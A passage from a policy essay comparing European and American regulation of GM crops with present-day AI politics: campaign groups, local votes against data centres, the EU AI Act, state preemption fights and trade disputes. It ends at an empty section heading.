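A companion article estimated that protest had raised the chance of Europe's moratorium by 30 to 50 percentage points. Readers criticised the arithmetic in an early version, which exaggerated the protests' influence by in effect assuming that the moratorium was certain once they took place. Harrison corrected the definition, but the corrected figure is still a judgement based on a few hours' reading per case, so it deserves little weight.

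Other objections concern the comparison between GM crops and AI. No government in the 1990s thought it would lose a war by falling behind in GM crops, but many officials think roughly that about AI. One critic added that most plant scientists regard Europe's GM rules as a mistake. The history is still just as useful as a guide to what works, but it is also a warning that a movement can win without being right. Another critic pointed out that farmers were already growing GM crops when Europe turned against them. If a future AI system were dangerous enough, a public reaction after its release could come too late.

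Harrison's description of AI politics is now out of date. Campaigners have more allies than they did. Members of Congress have drafted bills that would let the government block dangerous models, and Senator Bernie Sanders called in December 2025 for a national moratorium on new data centres. AI companies also earn tens of billions of dollars a year from customers who could leave. Harrison judged that the AI lobby was probably no bigger than the biotechnology lobby, which spent over $140 million in the United States between 1998 and 2003, but one pro-industry election fund raised nearly that much in its first few months.

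### Who campaigns on AI now

The groups most worried about catastrophe are small but have good access to politicians. PauseAI, founded in 2023, wants an international halt to training the most advanced AI systems. Its protest outside Google DeepMind's London office in June 2025 drew about 60 people. Some 60 British parliamentarians then signed its open letter accusing Google of breaking a promise on safety reporting. ControlAI concentrates on lobbying lawmakers, and by December 2025 more than 100 British parliamentarians had backed its call for binding rules.

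The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, has sought a broad range of supporters. Its October 2025 statement calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at nearly all mental tasks, until scientists broadly agree it can be done safely and the public supports it. More than 100,000 people have signed, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, the Trump ally Steve Bannon and Prince Harry.

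Campaigners for children have got products changed sooner. Parents sued Character.AI, which makes chatbots that play characters, and OpenAI after teenagers who had used their chatbots killed themselves. In November 2025 Character.AI stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters. This is about as close as an AI company has come to withdrawing a product under public pressure, although lawsuits and the prospect of new laws probably influenced the decision more than lost sales did.

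Unions have pressured employers that use AI. About 11,500 Hollywood screenwriters struck for 148 days in 2023 and won a contract under which studios may use AI but cannot credit it as an author or make writers use it. The studios were customers for AI, and the writers could stop them making films.

Both sides have also put money into elections. Leading the Future, a fund backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had raised $125 million by the end of 2025 to support candidates who favour light national rules. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which backs candidates who want stronger safeguards. The industry's side fared worse in November's midterms despite its money.

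Anthropic's donation suggests that the American AI industry is less united than American agribusiness was. But the European split over GM crops was different, because supermarkets could abandon the crops and lose almost nothing, while Anthropic sells frontier models itself and wants rules it can accept.

### Is there an AI supermarket?

An equivalent of Tesco would need to be one of a few companies that control access to the public. It would also have to fear for its reputation and be able to do without the product. Several kinds of business meet some of these conditions.

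AI companies' business customers, such as banks, retailers and software companies, put AI into services that carry their own names, so they would share the blame if it went wrong. Many can also switch models fairly easily. But while supermarkets that gave up GM soya bought ordinary soya, a business that drops one company's model will probably buy another's, because AI saves it money or improves what it sells.

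Apple and Google control nearly all app downloads on Western phones. In January 2026, after people used Elon Musk's chatbot Grok to make sexualised images of real people, three US senators and a coalition of campaign groups urged both companies to remove Grok from their app stores. Both kept it, though Grok's maker restricted the image tool. Google also sells its own AI models, and people can still reach a chatbot through a web browser if its app is removed.

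**Cloud companies.** Frontier developers need enormous amounts of computing, and a handful of companies rent it out. Pressure on those companies would be powerful if they had no financial interest in the developers, but Microsoft owns a large stake in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google have invested billions in Anthropic.

Insurers could discourage some uses of AI without opposing the technology, because their concern is pricing its risks. In late 2025 several American insurers, including AIG and W. R. Berkley, asked regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from some business policies. If such exclusions became common, companies might avoid uses they could not insure. That would affect risky uses more than whole models, and insurers are poor at pricing catastrophes that have never happened.

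**Public buyers.** Governments can attach safety conditions to their contracts, but they may want fewer restrictions. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the US military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products. OpenAI promptly signed its own contract with the Pentagon.

The public response to that contract was the closest thing yet to a consumer revolt. The analytics firm Sensor Tower found that US uninstalls of the ChatGPT app roughly quadrupled in a day, and Anthropic's app rose to the top of Apple's download chart. OpenAI soon added wording against domestic surveillance to its contract. So customers can make an AI company change its conduct when a competitor offers something they prefer. But these customers moved from one frontier developer to another, which did not reduce the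 market for frontier models.

### The votes against data centres

American towns have had more success at refusing AI than any of these businesses. On 3 November 2026, voters in 10 states decided 41 local measures on data centres, according to a CNBC count quoted in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). They voted against data centres in 40 of them (Stanciuc, *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes*, 2026).

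Ohio had 21 of the data centre measures. Voters in Piqua, Urbana and three other places approved outright bans, while those in Conneaut, Defiance, Oregon and Sunbury banned data centres that use more than 25 megawatts (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*). The large sites that train frontier models use hundreds of megawatts, so this limit would keep them out too. Some of the seven measures in Illinois were only advisory.

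The campaign against data centres looks like the anti-GM campaign in some ways. Local groups found a decision they could influence, and politicians noticed. In Texas, the Democrat James Talarico won a Senate seat after calling for an end to a tax break for data centres that is projected to cost the state $3.3 billion (Ruddock, 2026, *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*). In an October poll, 71% of Ohioans favoured a temporary ban on building new data centres.

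The voters mostly objected to living near a data centre. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) lists energy bills, land use and local control as their concerns, and *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) adds pollution. A developer could address many of these concerns by paying for its own power or building somewhere else. Similar changes would not have helped Monsanto, because shoppers objected to the soybeans themselves.

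A ban on data centres in Piqua also doesn't stop people there from using a chatbot that runs on computers in another state, much as European farmers feed their pigs on GM soya from Brazil. Suppliers in several countries had to change what they made when Tesco dropped GM ingredients, but an AI company turned down by one town can train the same model elsewhere and sell it to the same customers. The votes would slow AI development only if so many places refused data centres that computing became scarce, and they would then hold back harmless models along with dangerous ones.

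## Why did European institutions tighten the rules while American ones held steady?

European opponents of GM crops had several ways to stop them. Each contested crop went to a vote, a minority of governments could deny it a majority, and any government could ban an approved crop at home. American opponents had no new law to amend and few votes they could try to win. For AI, the positions have partly reversed. The European Commission supervises frontier models by itself, while American states keep passing laws that the federal government has so far failed to stop.

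### Who wrote the European law

In the mid-1980s the Commission was as divided over biotechnology as the US government. Officials responsible for research saw little new in GM organisms, and at first they had more influence. In 1985 the Commission set up a committee of five directorates, or departments, to prepare rules. The environment directorate led the work on releases into the open and chose to regulate genetic engineering as a process. The research directorate objected strongly but could not change the draft once it had gone to ministers.

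Skogstad (2011), in *Constructing a Transnational Policy Paradigm in the European Union*, explains why the environment directorate won. Member states had committed in 1987 to a single market, and Denmark and Germany were already moving to regulate biotechnology on their own. Different national laws would have divided that market, so even officials who disliked special rules for GM organisms had a reason to want a common law. The environment directorate argued that a strict law would help the industry by calming the public. The European Parliament was even more hostile, and a proposal there to ban some GM products for five years failed by one vote. The biotechnology companies opposed the law but were too poorly organised to stop it.

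The choice of directorate had a lasting effect. The 1990 directive was an environmental law, so environment ministers voted on contested crops. Agriculture ministers, who dealt with farmers' costs every week, might have voted differently.

### How a minority stopped approvals

Between 1995 and 2004 the fifteen governments shared 87 votes, weighted roughly by population. A proposal needed 62 to pass, so any group with 26 could block it. The five governments that called for a suspension in June 1999 had 30: ten each for France and Italy, five for Greece, three for Denmark and two for Luxembourg.

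Governments could block a majority without legally ending an application. If ministers failed to act within three months, the Commission had to adopt its own proposal, as with Bt11 sweetcorn later. It did this with Bt-176 maize in January 1997, although only France had voted for it. After 1998 the Commission mostly stopped advancing applications to the stage where it would have to decide alone, so the moratorium depended on its caution as well as on the governments' votes.

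This procedure let governments avoid blame. A minister could oppose an unpopular crop, or abstain, knowing the Commission would have to answer for any approval. Skogstad finds that national governments have little incentive to defend unpopular EU decisions because they compete with EU bodies.

Even after the Commission approved a crop, the country that had first received the application could block it by withholding the required written consent. France did this for two types of oilseed rape.

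The safeguard clause also let individual governments ban crops the EU had approved. The EU was supposed to decide within three months whether a ban could stand, but the first bans lasted for years without a decision. Ministers protected the bans in 2005, and in March 2009 a large majority voted to keep those in Austria and Hungary. Governments that did not want to ban a crop themselves were often unwilling to force it on a neighbour.

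### Why a few bans moved the whole EU

Bernauer (2003), in *Genes, Trade, and Regulation*, calls the result "ratcheting up". A ban in Austria meant that a seed company could no longer sell the same product throughout the single market. The Commission, whose job includes protecting that market, could either try to force Austria to lift its ban or raise EU standards until Austria was satisfied. Forcing Austria was hopeless while about half the member states had strong public support for strict rules. Governments that favoured GM crops therefore kept accepting stricter rules, because they thought a divided market would be worse for them.

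The labelling and tracing laws of 2003 fit this description well. Skogstad interviewed participants in the negotiations and found that both sides had reasons to accept labels. The biotechnology industry wanted approvals to restart and had learned that it could not dismiss consumers' fears. Greenpeace had given up hope of a complete ban but expected shops to avoid labelled food, which would have much the same effect.

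But the concessions did not achieve what the Commission wanted, because the strict countries kept their bans even after they got their new laws. A government that can tighten its own rules at any time has little reason to stop when other governments adopt equally strict ones.

### Green ministers

Of the fifteen environment ministers who met in June 1999, four belonged to Green parties. They split, with the French and Italian ministers signing the call for a suspension and the Finnish and German ministers signing the milder text. The ministers of Denmark, Greece and Luxembourg, who were not Greens, also signed the call for a suspension.

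The Greens may have mattered most in France. The conservative government that supported Bt-176 in 1996 lost power the next year to a coalition that included the Greens, whose Dominique Voynet became environment minister. The new government still cleared Bt maize for planting in 1998, but Voynet opposed GM crops from inside it and helped turn it against new approvals. France's ten votes mattered because without them and Italy's, the other three governments and their later allies, Austria and Belgium, would have had only 19 votes, seven short of a blocking minority.

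### Washington had little to vote on

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had views quite similar to those of the European environment directorate. It wanted new procedures for assessing the risks of GM organisms, while the White House science office and the Department of Agriculture wanted to promote the industry and judge only its products. The White House placed its 1984 working group under its council on economic affairs. The group met in private, and the EPA was a member but did not lead it.

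The group's decision to rely on existing laws also kept the question out of Congress. A biotechnology bill would have gone through committees and public hearings, and opponents could have attached conditions to it or traded votes over it. Without one, opponents had to persuade Congress to take up a subject that few members cared about. The Senate agriculture committee held no hearings on GM food until 1999, and a labelling bill introduced that November did not advance.

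Opponents could still sue. In 2000 a federal judge upheld the FDA's policy of treating most GM food like any other food. Opponents had more success in 2007, when another judge stopped new planting of Roundup Ready alfalfa because the Department of Agriculture had not fully studied the crop's environmental effects. The Supreme Court overturned that nationwide ban in 2010, and the department cleared the crop again the next year. An American court could therefore hold up one crop for almost four years, but the delay ended once the department had finished the required study. A European minister could keep objecting even after every study was complete.

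Bernauer calls the American system "centralized laxity". Three federal bodies made most of the decisions, and states had little room to be stricter. But he thinks the rules were lax mainly because the public was fairly unconcerned and anti-GM campaigns were weak. Federal institutions were an extra barrier to stricter rules, and would have mattered more if public pressure had grown.

### Did Europe become the America of the 1970s?

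The political scientist David Vogel places the crop dispute in a longer history. From the 1960s to the mid-1980s, American health and environmental rules were usually stricter than European ones. After 1962, the FDA approved new drugs years later than British and German regulators did. American agencies banned pesticides that Britain, with the same evidence, still allowed. A 1958 American law prohibited any food additive that caused cancer in laboratory animals, however small the risk to people. European officials, who settled such questions quietly with industry, thought the Americans were too easily alarmed.

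Vogel argues that Europe then replaced the United States as the stricter regulator. The EU banned growth hormones in beef and a hormone that increases cows' milk yield, both of which the United States permits. In trade disputes, Europeans had complained about American rules on fuel economy and tuna, but by the late 1990s Americans were complaining about European rules on beef and seeds. In Vogel's view, American officials regulated GM crops much as European officials had regulated in the 1970s, working closely with industry and mostly excluding campaigners.

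He gives three reasons why Europe tightened its rules. Public demand for strict rules spread from Germany, Denmark and the Netherlands to Britain, France and Italy. The EU gained powers over the environment and consumer protection, and a strict law in any one country put the issue before all the others. Finally, failures such as the handling of mad cow disease destroyed trust in regulators.

This account makes good sense of the late 1990s, but it has trouble with the beginning and with the American side:

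- The GM directive came before the food scandals of 1996. Skogstad's account of rival national laws and a threatened single market fits that period better.
- Europe did not move steadily towards caution. The notification route that the EU opened for some GM foods in 1997 was partly an attempt to match international practice.
- Lost trust explains why Europe became stricter, but not why the United States stopped leading. In his 2012 book *The Politics of Precaution*, Vogel adds that Republicans turned against new regulation after about 1990.

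In 2026 the EU postponed its duties for high-risk AI, while American states added new ones. This fits poorly with any general rule about European caution drawn from Vogel's history.

### Vermont's label and the law that replaced it

American states did try to tighten the rules on GM food, but they faced legal obstacles. In 1994 Vermont required labels on milk from cows treated with the milk hormone. Two years later a federal appeals court blocked the law, holding that consumers' curiosity was not a good enough reason to force companies to make a statement.

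In May 2014 Vermont tried again and became the first state to require GM labels on food without waiting for other states. Connecticut and Maine had passed similar laws, but theirs would take effect only if enough nearby states did the same. Vermont's would apply from 1 July 2016, with fines of up to $1,000 a day for each product. Food manufacturers sued, and in April 2015 a judge refused to suspend the law.

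Vermont has only about 625,000 people, but General Mills, Campbell and several other large manufacturers announced in early 2016 that they would label their products nationwide, because separate packaging for Vermont would have been too expensive. Bernauer had described this chain of events in 2003 as the most likely way for American rules to tighten, although he expected a large state to start it.

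The manufacturers had also been asking Congress for preemption, a federal law that would override state labeling laws. In 2015 the House passed a bill that would have replaced state labels with voluntary ones, but it stalled in the Senate. Once Vermont's deadline arrived, enough senators accepted a compromise. President Obama signed it on 29 July 2016, ending Vermont's law four weeks after it took effect.

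The federal law made disclosure compulsory but let companies use a code that shoppers scan with a phone. The Department of Agriculture's rules exempted refined oil with no detectable modified DNA and allowed up to 5% accidental GM content in each ingredient, compared with the EU's 0.9%.

Companies on both sides of the Atlantic wanted one rule for the whole market. The EU could adopt one only by satisfying its strictest governments, so its rule was strict. Congress could set a national rule without Vermont's consent, and it chose a weaker one.

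### The campaign to override state AI laws

Congress has had much more trouble overriding state AI laws. In 2025 House Republicans added to a budget bill a ten-year ban on enforcing them, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it (Addicting Info, *Who gets to regulate AI?*). That November, Republicans were looking for another way to pass preemption (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*), but that effort also failed.

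President Trump then tried to act without Congress. In an executive order of 11 December 2025, he told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws that were more than "minimally burdensome". He also told the Commerce Department to list such laws, and threatened to withhold some federal grants, including money for broadband. The White House said it would leave alone laws that protect children and consumers or prevent fraud, according to the Associated Press' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026).

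Only the Constitution, a treaty, a federal statute or a regulation based on one can override a state law. An executive order cannot, so the Trump administration had to rely on lawsuits and money. In April 2026 the Justice Department joined a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination. Colorado replaced the law with a narrower one in May, though it had already delayed the original after industry complaints. A federal proposal in July still singled out the repealed version, as Sequeira (2026) reported in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*.

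The federal government has been less successful in Minnesota, which banned tools that generate fake nude images of people. xAI sued days before the ban took effect in August, and the Justice Department backed the company (Constantin (2026), *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*). In September the judge refused to suspend the ban, mainly because xAI had waited nearly three months after the law passed to sue and had not shown that it would suffer irreparable harm (AI Challenge Watch, *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*). xAI has appealed, so its free-speech argument could still succeed.

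The threats did not deter other states. The Associated Press found that legislators, including Republicans, introduced more AI bills in 2026 than in 2025. Illinois has joined California and New York in regulating frontier developers. Its bill, which passed almost unanimously, adds a requirement that an independent auditor check whether developers follow their own safety policies. Each state is starting from the last one's law, the same kind of ratcheting up that Bernauer saw in Europe.

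### From overriding the states to building on them

Bills in Congress changed direction during 2026. In June, Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, proposed a draft bill that would make large developers deal with catastrophic risks and, in exchange, bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. A safety group told Roll Call, in *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), that the plan did too little about the dangers. Prominent members of both parties also attacked it.

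A Senate draft in September would still have overridden state laws, but it offered the states' defenders more in return by imposing a duty of care on AI companies and letting the government block unsafe models (Stan (2026), *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). By early December, after the Democrats' victory in the midterms, Trahan's own bill had dropped the override, and neither of its two main rivals included one. Hashim and colleagues call this "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable".

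Federal preemption of state AI laws could easily return. Any bill needs President Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both houses, and Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, expects the threat of a veto to favour lighter rules. Londono writes for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that would welcome that result, but is right about the votes a bill needs. The states will keep their laws if Trump refuses any bill that leaves those laws in place and Democrats refuse any bill that removes them.

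Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, also expects the patchwork to survive the midterms, though she thinks the elections could lead to a federal standard. The GM labelling law is a reason to take that possibility seriously. A Republican Congress and a Democratic president agreed on it within weeks of Vermont's deadline, because complying with Vermont's rules would have been costly for manufacturers and they were willing to accept a mild federal requirement instead. California's law has not yet put similar pressure on frontier developers, since most of them already published safety policies, but a state law requiring approval before release might.

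### Can one European country bar a frontier model?

Suppose Austria's government decided that Heron, the imaginary frontier model that is good at hacking, was too dangerous for Austrians. Under the AI Act, it could not ban the model. Only the Commission, acting through its AI Office, can enforce the duties on general-purpose models or order one off the market. The AI Office also supervises most products that Heron's developer builds on the model, so Austria could not ban those either. It could give the Commission its evidence and press for action, but ministers would not vote on the matter.

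National authorities have more power over what other companies build. They will supervise most high-risk systems, such as a hiring tool based on Heron, once the duties for those systems apply. Austria's authority could order such a tool off the Austrian market if the tool endangered people's health, safety or rights, even if it met all the Act's requirements.

The Act's safeguard procedure for these bans, unlike the one for GM crops, does not give ministers a vote. If another country or the Commission objects to a ban imposed on a tool for breaking the rules, the Commission decides whether the ban is justified. If it is, all the other countries must also act against the tool. If it isn't, Austria must lift the ban. A group of sympathetic governments therefore could not keep an unjustified ban in place the way one did for Austria's maize ban.

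This depends on the Commission using its powers, and in the 1990s it often preferred not to. National authorities were also slow to start, which the EU gave as one of the reasons for its 2026 amendment.

A determined government can also use other laws. On 31 March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and the company made ChatGPT unavailable there for about four weeks. When OpenAI restored access, it had added an age check and a form that let Europeans object to the use of their data in training. Italy's order had changed the product for people in other countries, much as Austria and its allies once changed the rules for GM crops. The authority also acted against the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek in January 2025.

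Italy could act alone in 2023 because OpenAI had no office in the EU. The company has since set one up in Ireland, and under EU data protection law the Irish regulator now takes the lead. Italy could still order an emergency halt, but normally for no more than three months. A lasting national ban on a chatbot would therefore be hard to defend against a developer with a European base.

### Which American states can tighten?

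Any American state can set its own AI rules until Congress or a court stops it. California has the most influence, because most leading American developers have their headquarters there and none would want to give up the California market. In 2023 the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small pens, even though nearly all the farms affected were in other states. A state could rely on that decision to keep out models whose developers had skipped certain safety tests.

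Free speech is a greater obstacle. Companies can argue that a state is forcing them to speak, as milk producers did against Vermont, or that it is restricting what their software may produce, as xAI does in Minnesota. Courts have not settled how far either argument protects a frontier developer. The privacy group EPIC, which has opposed each federal attempt at preemption since December 2025, maintains that no president or agency can erase state AI laws (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). Even if EPIC is right, Congress could still preempt California's AI laws, as it did Vermont's labeling law for genetically modified food.

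## Was it protectionism, and did the trade dispute bring the rules closer?

American politicians and farm groups often accused Europe of using safety as an excuse to protect its own producers. Some European producers stood to gain from keeping GM crops out, but there is little sign that they shaped the rules. The United States, Canada and Argentina took the EU to the WTO and won in 2006, yet the European market for GM food stayed mostly closed.

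Washington now makes a similar accusation about European technology laws, mainly those on competition and online content. The AI Act has been only a small part of the dispute. AI also differs from soybeans in that the American government sometimes stops its own companies from exporting it.

### Who stood to gain from keeping GM crops out?

The best evidence for the accusation concerns pesticide makers. In a 2009 article, the economists Gregory Graff, Gal Hochman and David Zilberman argued that European companies were strong in farm chemicals but had fallen behind American ones in crop biotechnology. GM crops threatened their chemical sales, because Bt maize needs less insecticide and Roundup Ready soybeans let farmers replace several older weedkillers with glyphosate. In the United States, makers of those older weedkillers had to cut their prices once farmers widely adopted the soybeans.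 European chemical companies therefore had less reason than Monsanto to fight for GM crops, and some had reason to welcome a delay.

Kym Anderson and Lee Ann Jackson made a similar argument about farmers, using an economic model of world trade. When American and Argentine farmers adopt GM crops in the model, their costs fall and so do world prices. European farmers gain less from the technology, so the lower prices hurt them. If the EU keeps GM crops out, its farmers escape some of that competition and are better off, although the European economy as a whole is worse off.

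Neither argument shows that the people who stood to gain asked for the rules. David Vogel rejects the protectionist explanation because Europe's main farm groups and seed companies wanted GM crops. Some small farmers, including members of the French union Confédération paysanne, did campaign against GM crops, but they objected to industrial farming at home as much as to imports.

The seed companies' position is understandable because several of the disputed crops were theirs. Bt-176 maize came from Ciba-Geigy in Switzerland, and the oilseed rape that France and Greece banned came from AgrEvo in Germany. AgrEvo also sold the matching weedkiller, so it had the same interest in GM seed as Monsanto. In 2012 the German company BASF moved the headquarters of its plant biotechnology business to North Carolina, citing the lack of acceptance in Europe. The move suggests that the rules were not protecting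 BASF.

The accusation of protectionism is weakest for soybeans. The EU grows few of them and has let them in without a tariff since the 1960s. Vogel points out that imported soy hardly competed with local crops and that European livestock farmers needed it for feed. The accusation is more plausible for maize, because the EU grows most of its own.

The rules also treated GM crops the same whether they were imported or domestic, as Howse and Horn emphasise in *European Communities*, their analysis of the WTO case. Argentina and Canada wanted to compare GM crops with ordinary ones instead. On that comparison, the rules did favour European farmers, because most of what they grew was not GM and much of what the Americans grew was. But the rules could have had that effect without anyone intending it.

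### The lost maize sales

American maize exporters suffered most. Their share of the EU's maize imports fell from 86% in 1995 to 12% in 1999. American farm groups put the loss at about $300 million a year, a large sum for the exporters involved but a small part of American maize exports.

Most of the lost sales had been to Spain and Portugal, under an arrangement that followed their entry into the European Community in 1986. The two countries had to adopt the Community's high tariffs on grain, and the Community compensated the United States by agreeing to let in about 2.5 million tonnes of maize a year at reduced rates. It did not promise that the maize would be American. After American shipments fell, much of the business went to Argentina, whose farmers also grew GM maize but kept to varieties the EU had approved.

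European maize farmers seem to have gained little of what the Americans lost, so if the policy was meant to protect European farmers, it worked badly.

Lost maize sales alone don't explain why the United States sued. A victory at the WTO might also discourage other countries from copying the EU, even if it didn't increase American maize sales to Spain. In 2002 Zambia refused American GM maize during a food shortage, and American officials blamed European attitudes. Robert Zoellick, then the US Trade Representative, called Europe's position "immoral".

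### What the WTO panel decided

The United States, Canada and Argentina asked for talks in May 2003 and for a panel of judges that August. They challenged the moratorium as a whole, the delays to particular crops, and national bans on approved crops. The American case is known as DS291.

Most of the trade dispute was about the WTO's agreement on sanitary and phytosanitary measures (the SPS Agreement), which covers rules that protect people, animals and plants from dangers such as pests, diseases and toxins. Governments must base these rules on science and a risk assessment. They must also run their approval procedures "without undue delay".

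The panel took three years and produced a report of about 1,000 pages. It found against the EU on delay, both for the general moratorium and for 24 of the 27 individual applications it examined, but on narrow grounds. *The WTO Panel on the EC-Biotech Dispute Releases Its Final Report*, a commentary for the American Society of International Law, explains that the panel refused to treat the moratorium as a safety measure in its own right and saw it instead as something that had slowed the EU's procedures. The panel therefore did not have to decide whether the EU had needed a risk assessment to justify the moratorium.

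The distinction mattered in practice because the EU had broken the rules by failing to decide. It could therefore comply by making a decision, even a refusal.

Science mattered more in the ruling on the national bans. The SPS Agreement lets a government restrict a product provisionally when there is too little evidence for a proper risk assessment, and Austria and the other countries relied on that exception. But the EU's own scientific committees had already assessed the crops and accepted them, so the panel concluded that there was enough evidence for a risk assessment and the exception did not apply. The governments needed risk assessments that supported their bans and had none, so all nine bans, in six countries, broke the agreement.

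This left the EU's lawyers in the awkward position of having to persuade the panel that their own colleagues' scientific judgement was inadequate, as Howse and Horn observe. Howse and Horn think the panel could have taken the doubts more seriously, because some of the bans followed a rigorous re-examination of the original assessments. They still consider it a difficult case for deference, since both European and American regulators had found the crops acceptable.

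The panel did not rule on whether GM crops were safe. It also did not decide whether the EU could require approval for them, because the three complainants had not challenged the EU legislation itself. The EU asked the panel to consider the precautionary principle and the Cartagena Protocol, a UN treaty on trade in GM organisms. The panel set the treaty aside because none of the complainants was a party to it, and called the legal status of the precautionary principle "unsettled".

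### Why winning did not open the market

By the time the panel reported in September 2006, the EU had been approving crops again for more than two years, so the panel told the EU to end the moratorium only "if, and to the extent that" it still existed. According to ASIL, the EU replied that the ruling would have no practical impact, and nobody appealed.

That reply was mostly right about approvals, though the ruling on national bans had some effect. In 2008 Austria allowed imports of two GM maizes it had banned, but it kept its ban on planting them. Canada settled its case in 2009 and Argentina in 2010, both in return for regular talks with the EU. The United States asked the WTO in January 2008 for permission to retaliate, then agreed to suspend the request.

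Retaliation might not have worked anyway. The United States had won an earlier WTO case over Europe's ban on beef from cattle treated with growth hormones. From 1999 it imposed 100% tariffs on about $117 million of European goods a year, but the EU kept the ban. A minister who gave way on GM crops would have angered voters at home to help exporters of cheese or chocolate, often in another EU country.

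The larger obstacle was that trade law binds governments, but much of the resistance came from shops. Tesco had promised customers that its own-brand food would contain no GM ingredients, and no WTO panel could order it to use them. The complaint also left out the EU's new labelling law, which gave food makers a continuing reason to avoid GM ingredients. The panel accepted that a measure with mixed aims could fail the SPS test and still be lawful for its other purposes, as long as it complied with other WTO agreements. For example, a government might defend a label as information for shoppers without having to show that GM food was dangerous.

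The dispute may have helped the Commission argue for restarting approvals, but the Commission had wanted that since at least 2001. The two sides moved further apart on labelling during the case. The EU adopted stricter labelling rules in September 2003, four months after the Americans complained.

### When one country approves a crop first

Countries can lose money over differences in timing even if they eventually reach the same decision. The most expensive example involved China.

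The Swiss company Syngenta developed an insect-resistant maize called MIR162. American regulators cleared it in 2010, and farmers first planted it commercially the next year. Syngenta had applied for approval in China, but Chinese regulators had not decided by November 2013, when the authorities there began turning away American cargoes containing traces of the maize. MIR162 grew on only about 3% of American maize land, but grain from many farms is shipped together, so most of the farmers who lost the Chinese market had never planted MIR162.

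The National Grain and Feed Association, an American trade group, estimated the damage to the industry at $1 billion to $2.9 billion. Syngenta disputed the estimate and blamed lower prices on a record harvest. China approved the maize in December 2014, and Syngenta later agreed to pay about $1.5 billion to settle claims by farmers and grain companies.

It is unclear why China took so long. Its officials may have been thorough, but the country also had large stocks of maize and domestic prices well above the world level. A government in that position can protect its farmers by leaving an application unanswered, and an outsider would struggle to prove that this was the motive. This is one reason the rule against undue delay is useful even though it is narrow.

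European ports had similar trouble in 2009, when they turned away American soy containing traces of GM maize that the EU had not yet approved. Feed makers complained, and in 2011 the EU began to tolerate up to 0.1% of such material in animal feed if an application for approval was already under way. The change accommodated American trade, but the EU made it mainly because European farmers needed soy, and it had little to do with the WTO ruling.

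AI companies can avoid most of this problem. A developer can offer a model in Texas while blocking it in France, because models don't get mixed together in transit as crops do. Meta did something close to this in 2024, when it withheld some of its image-reading models from the EU over uncertainty about European rules. Models that anyone can download are harder to contain, since a copy published in one country can be running in another within minutes.

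Software built on other companies' models is a closer match for the grain trade. Suppose a German firm sells hospitals a tool that relies on Heron to summarise patients' notes. If the Commission restricts Heron, the firm loses its product even though the tool itself met every requirement. Like the farmers who never planted MIR162, the firm would be harmed by a decision about somebody else's technology.

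### Trump's investigation of European technology fines

The United States took the crop dispute to the WTO, but it now relies mainly on its own trade law. Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974 lets the government impose tariffs or other penalties for foreign practices that it judges unfair to American commerce. The US Trade Representative both investigates and decides complaints.

On 16 December 2025 the Trade Representative's office threatened to use such powers over European digital rules. MacRumors' *Trump Administration Threatens Retaliation Over EU's DMA and DSA Enforcement* (2025) quotes its warning that American law permits "fees or restrictions on foreign services". The office named European companies that it said had long enjoyed free access to the American market, including the French developer Mistral AI, according to Accounting Today's *US threatens to retaliate against EU firms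 over digital tax*. A dispute about online platforms could therefore hurt a European AI company that had no part in it.

The threat came up again in July 2026. *US lawmakers press Trump to open trade probe into EU tech rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a letter asking for a Section 301 investigation of two European laws. The Digital Markets Act limits how the largest online platforms can use their power over competitors, and the Digital Services Act deals with illegal content. On 23 July the Commission fined Google €890 million under the Digital Markets Act for favouring its own search services and app store. President Trump replied the next day, "We will immediately initiate a 301 Investigation" (Reuters, *Trump says U.S. to launch EU probe over ‘illegal’ Google fine*, 2026). He also predicted "a substantial TARIFF".

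To open an investigation, the Trade Representative has to publish a notice defining the practices in question, ask the foreign government for consultations and invite comments. USTR's *Public Hearing Transcript* (2026) lists these steps for another of this year's cases, which began with a notice in June and reached a public hearing in September. No such notice appears to have followed Trump's post by early December, so the investigation of technology fines seems to be a threat that the administration has not yet carried out.

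The threat does not clearly include the AI Act either. Trump complained about fines, but the Commission could not fine developers of general-purpose models until 2 August, nine days later. In USTR's *Ambassador Greer Issues Statement on the European Union Creating Uncertainty* (2026), Trade Representative Jamieson Greer objected to the Digital Markets Act "and other actions" without mentioning AI rules. The most detailed argument for a Section 301 case, *The Case for Using Section 301 to Retaliate Against Discriminatory EU Policies* (2026), is also about the Digital Markets Act. It was published by ITIF, a Washington think tank that receives money from technology companies.

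Greer could still write a notice broad enough to cover AI. That seems most likely if the Commission's first large fine under the AI Act falls on an American developer.

The tariffs proposed on 25 November 2026 came from an investigation opened in March into whether foreign governments encourage too much manufacturing, not from Trump's July announcement. Financial News' *USTR proposes 15% tariff on EU goods* (2026) reports that the tariff would be 15% on most EU goods, with comments due by 5 January 2027 and hearings from 25 January. The evidence against the EU includes the size of its manufacturing sector, about 16% of its economy compared with no more than 10% in the United States. The sectors named are cars, chemicals and pharmaceuticals. The EU had accepted roughly the same rate in its 2025 trade deal, before the US Supreme Court struck down the tariffs on which the deal was based.

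### Did Washington soften the AI Act?

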